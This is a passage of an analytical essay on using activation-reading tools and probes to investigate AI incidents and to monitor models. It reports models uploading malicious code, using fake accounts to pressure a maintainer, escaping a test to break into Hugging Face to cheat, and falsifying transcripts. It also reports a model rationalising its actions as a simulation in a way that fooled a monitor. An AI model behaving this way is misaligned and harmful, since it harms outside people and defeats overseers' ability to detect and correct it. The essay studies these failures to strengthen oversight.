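The investigators used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. They found three hints that the model had doubts it didn't write down:

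- In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens found words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.
- The model's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real.
- When investigators interrupted the transcript with questions and the model called its actions harmless, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) came with repeated NLA descriptions of rationalising.

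Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The first difference is small. The second result lacks a control like the first's, and an NLA might write that a payment page is real because the page in the text was real, whatever the model believed. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the third result, which is that a model writing an argument for carrying on is literally building a justification for carrying on.

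The investigation of another incident, which involved an unreleased research model, did include a comparison. The investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It often answered that it would not, then continued anyway, and 10 of 210 such answers had a stable signal of rationalising. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is a better design, but the comparison group must be large because the signal appeared in only about 5% of the first group. If the comparison group contained only 15 answers, for example, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal even if the true rate was the same.

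Behavioural experiments gave clearer results. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown its tool outputs one at a time, classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real at 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model described it as real from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% of runs still went beyond the exercise. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

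These experiments show that moderate evidence of real-world harm wasn't enough to stop Mythos 5, though they don't establish what the model believed. A developer can use this behavioral result when deciding what to fix in training, without reading the model's activations.

Anthropic puts the most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Experience is a fair reason to prefer a method, but written reasoning misled the company in July. Measured error rates would be a better basis for ranking the methods, but nobody has them yet for questions about what a model believed.

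The same reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic reviewed the incident with part of the system that checks its internal use of Claude, in which a prompted Opus 4.8 reads transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the talk of a simulation as a sign that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This supports internal monitors less than it first appears to. The best text monitor for this incident was the same model with less to read, so an internal monitor would have to beat 50%, not 1%. A probe for the model's awareness of doing harm might also have failed to flag the incident if Mythos 5 had persuaded itself as well as the monitor. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case, since the monitor in the research model's incident raised an alarm only because the model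 had noticed the harm and written about it.

### Investigations without internal evidence

In July 2026, AISI's own testing led to a similar incident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

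In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and questioned the models. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. The researchers warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder, as happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 monitor.

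AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models did better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being tested. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, since either would make a model behave well in the tests. An internal measure of test awareness could help if it were reliable enough.

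Investigators had less to examine after the largest incident of the summer, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how to cheat on the test. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI afterwards. Henry (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026) notes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the word "activation" never appears in METR's 91-page report. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

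METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out having missed better attempts. Henry concludes that investigators need evidence other than what a system writes about itself. That is reasonable, although storing transcripts where agents can't edit them would prevent much of this falsification. Using internal evidence after an incident also requires keeping the model's weights, because investigators must run the model to recompute activations from a transcript.

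The text monitor that might have prevented the break-in wasn't running. OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the first failure was a gap in coverage, which a more accurate monitor would not have fixed.

### Where each company places its monitors

By December, Anthropic was using internal readings for more than investigations. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says his team changed its priorities partly because of the growing need for forensic work after incidents. In the table's terms, Anthropic relies on translated activations for leads and for some monitoring alongside other safeguards. It relies more heavily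 on its probes for weapons requests, which contribute directly to blocking a response.

At OpenAI, activation probes are the first layer of a system meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. False alarms at this layer do little harm because later layers check them, but misses may be more serious if the probes determine what the later layers check. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are especially useful tests because no researcher designed the misbehaviour.

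Google DeepMind's published use is narrower. Its Gemini probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks, where the company can measure both error rates on realistic data. Its interpretability researchers are cautious about more ambitious uses. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, agents and long chains of thought. Members of the team have also argued that researchers lack good enough test cases to evaluate a deception detector.

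All three companies therefore rely most heavily on internal monitors for harmful requests, where the evidence is strongest. For a model's own misbehaviour, they describe using internal monitors alongside other checks, and none claims that such a monitor is enough to justify a release.

### Who checks the monitors

Outsiders can seldom test these descriptions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first three of the six claims are that monitors run wherever the developer uses its models internally, that they would detect a model operating outside the developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

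Developers need to show separately that a monitor can be trusted, because they often build monitors from their own models, and a model might fail to report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. A linear probe is much less prone to this problem because it only computes a weighted sum. An NLA is more prone to it because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model being examined. Evaluators could test for this problem by checking the same transcripts with a simple probe or with descriptions written by another model.

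METR's agreement with Anthropic covers an independent investigation of the company's four incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that METR has also questioned the methodology of a risk report. To assess internal monitors, reviewers would also need to run them on cases the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise they can check the company's reasoning from the monitors' readings but not the accuracy of those readings.

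Customers have even less access. In *J-Space, Ten Weeks On*, the security company Mitiga complains that AI companies still don't offer the feed of J-space readings it had requested ten weeks earlier. A raw feed would probably be of little use to most customers, who don't have the error rates needed to interpret it, and it might help attackers learn what sets off an alarm.

### Protection now or false confidence

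Supporters of early use point out that even a weak monitor helps when added to other safeguards. Suppose a company's text monitors and reviewers miss 20% of serious misbehaviour, and an internal monitor catches 30% of what they miss. The share that escapes falls to 14%, and running a probe takes very little computation. By using a monitor, companies also learn how it fails. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that most influenced his team's turn to practical problems.

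The sceptics' best reply is that the new monitor may reassure the company, leading it to review less carefully or remove another check. If the older safeguards then miss 30% of problems instead of 20%, and the monitor misses 70% of those, the share that escapes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, slightly more than the 20% that escaped without the monitor. False reassurance is more likely when the monitor reports in fluent English, because "the model is not trying to deceive anyone" sounds like a finding even when it is a guess.

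A company might become less careful because it has an internal monitor, but it can guard against this. It can set staffing and thresholds for its other safeguards as if the monitor did not exist, and measure their performance separately. A useless monitor would then, at worst, waste some reviewing time. Refusing to run the monitor would forgo its detections and would not make anyone more careful.

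The sceptics have a stronger case on release decisions. These decisions concern rare failures in untested situations, but developers measure detection rates on faults they already know about. More tests on planted faults make those rates more precise, but they can't establish that an unplanned hidden aim would look the same inside the model. AISI makes a similar point about monitoring in general, describing the efficacy and limits of many techniques as poorly understood. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that Anthropic's approach looks adequate if AI safety mostly requires competence and care, but that things look grim if the problems go well beyond that.

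Supporters of internal monitoring can answer that no other evidence comes with a guarantee either. Companies will decide whether to release models in any case, and without internal evidence those decisions would depend more on behavioural tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. This is a good reason to look at a monitor's readings, but not to treat a model as safe because the monitor found nothing. The most defensible rule at present is to let an internal finding delay a release once another method has confirmed it, and to give very little weight to the absence of a finding.

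### A J-space signal for unstated test awareness

Gurnee and colleagues built a score for test awareness from J-lens readings of "fictional" and "simulation". It is a good candidate for this standard because companies badly need such a measure. The published evidence supports using the score as a lead, so a high score gives an auditor good reason to investigate whether the model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. The score falls when researchers make prompts more realistic, and ablating a similar set of words made the model behave worse in the blackmail test.

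The score could also help auditors choose which transcripts to read first, though there is less evidence for this use. Its published AUROC measures only agreement with an NLA. The score still needs to be compared with the judgments of a language model that reads each transcript and rates how staged it looks. If that model ranked the transcripts in much the same order, the J-lens score would give auditors information about the test rather than the model being tested.

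A high score could trigger an automatic rerun with the test-related words ablated, alongside a control run that ablates unrelated words. Blocking makes little sense, because recognising a test isn't harmful, whereas a false alarm that triggered a rerun would use only some extra compute. Such reruns might also help settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. If the newer models still behaved well under ablation, that would favour the explanation that training had improved them.

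The score is hard to use in a release decision because nobody knows its detection rate. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. By the usual rule of thumb, its true rate of misbehaviour is then probably below 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. Now suppose that runs where the model recognised the test are worthless as evidence. If the score flags 300 runs and we exclude them, the remaining 700 give a limit of about 0.43%. But if the score catches only half of the runs where the model recognised the test, only 400 informative runs remain, and the limit is 0.75%. A developer can't choose between these figures without blind tests on models whose awareness is known, repeated for each new model. The published score was for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

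Discarding every high-scoring run would also be a mistake. A high score is a reason to discount good behaviour but not bad behaviour, because test awareness can make a model behave better or worse. In the blackmail test, it apparently made the model behave better. In the hacking exercise that Anthropic simulated after the incidents, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it seemed to believe that something about the situation was fake, so discarding those runs would remove the worst behaviour in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same should apply when the only sign of such a suspicion comes from the J-lens.

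The score would fail as a main defence even if it were perfectly accurate, because a model can do great harm without suspecting that it is in a test.
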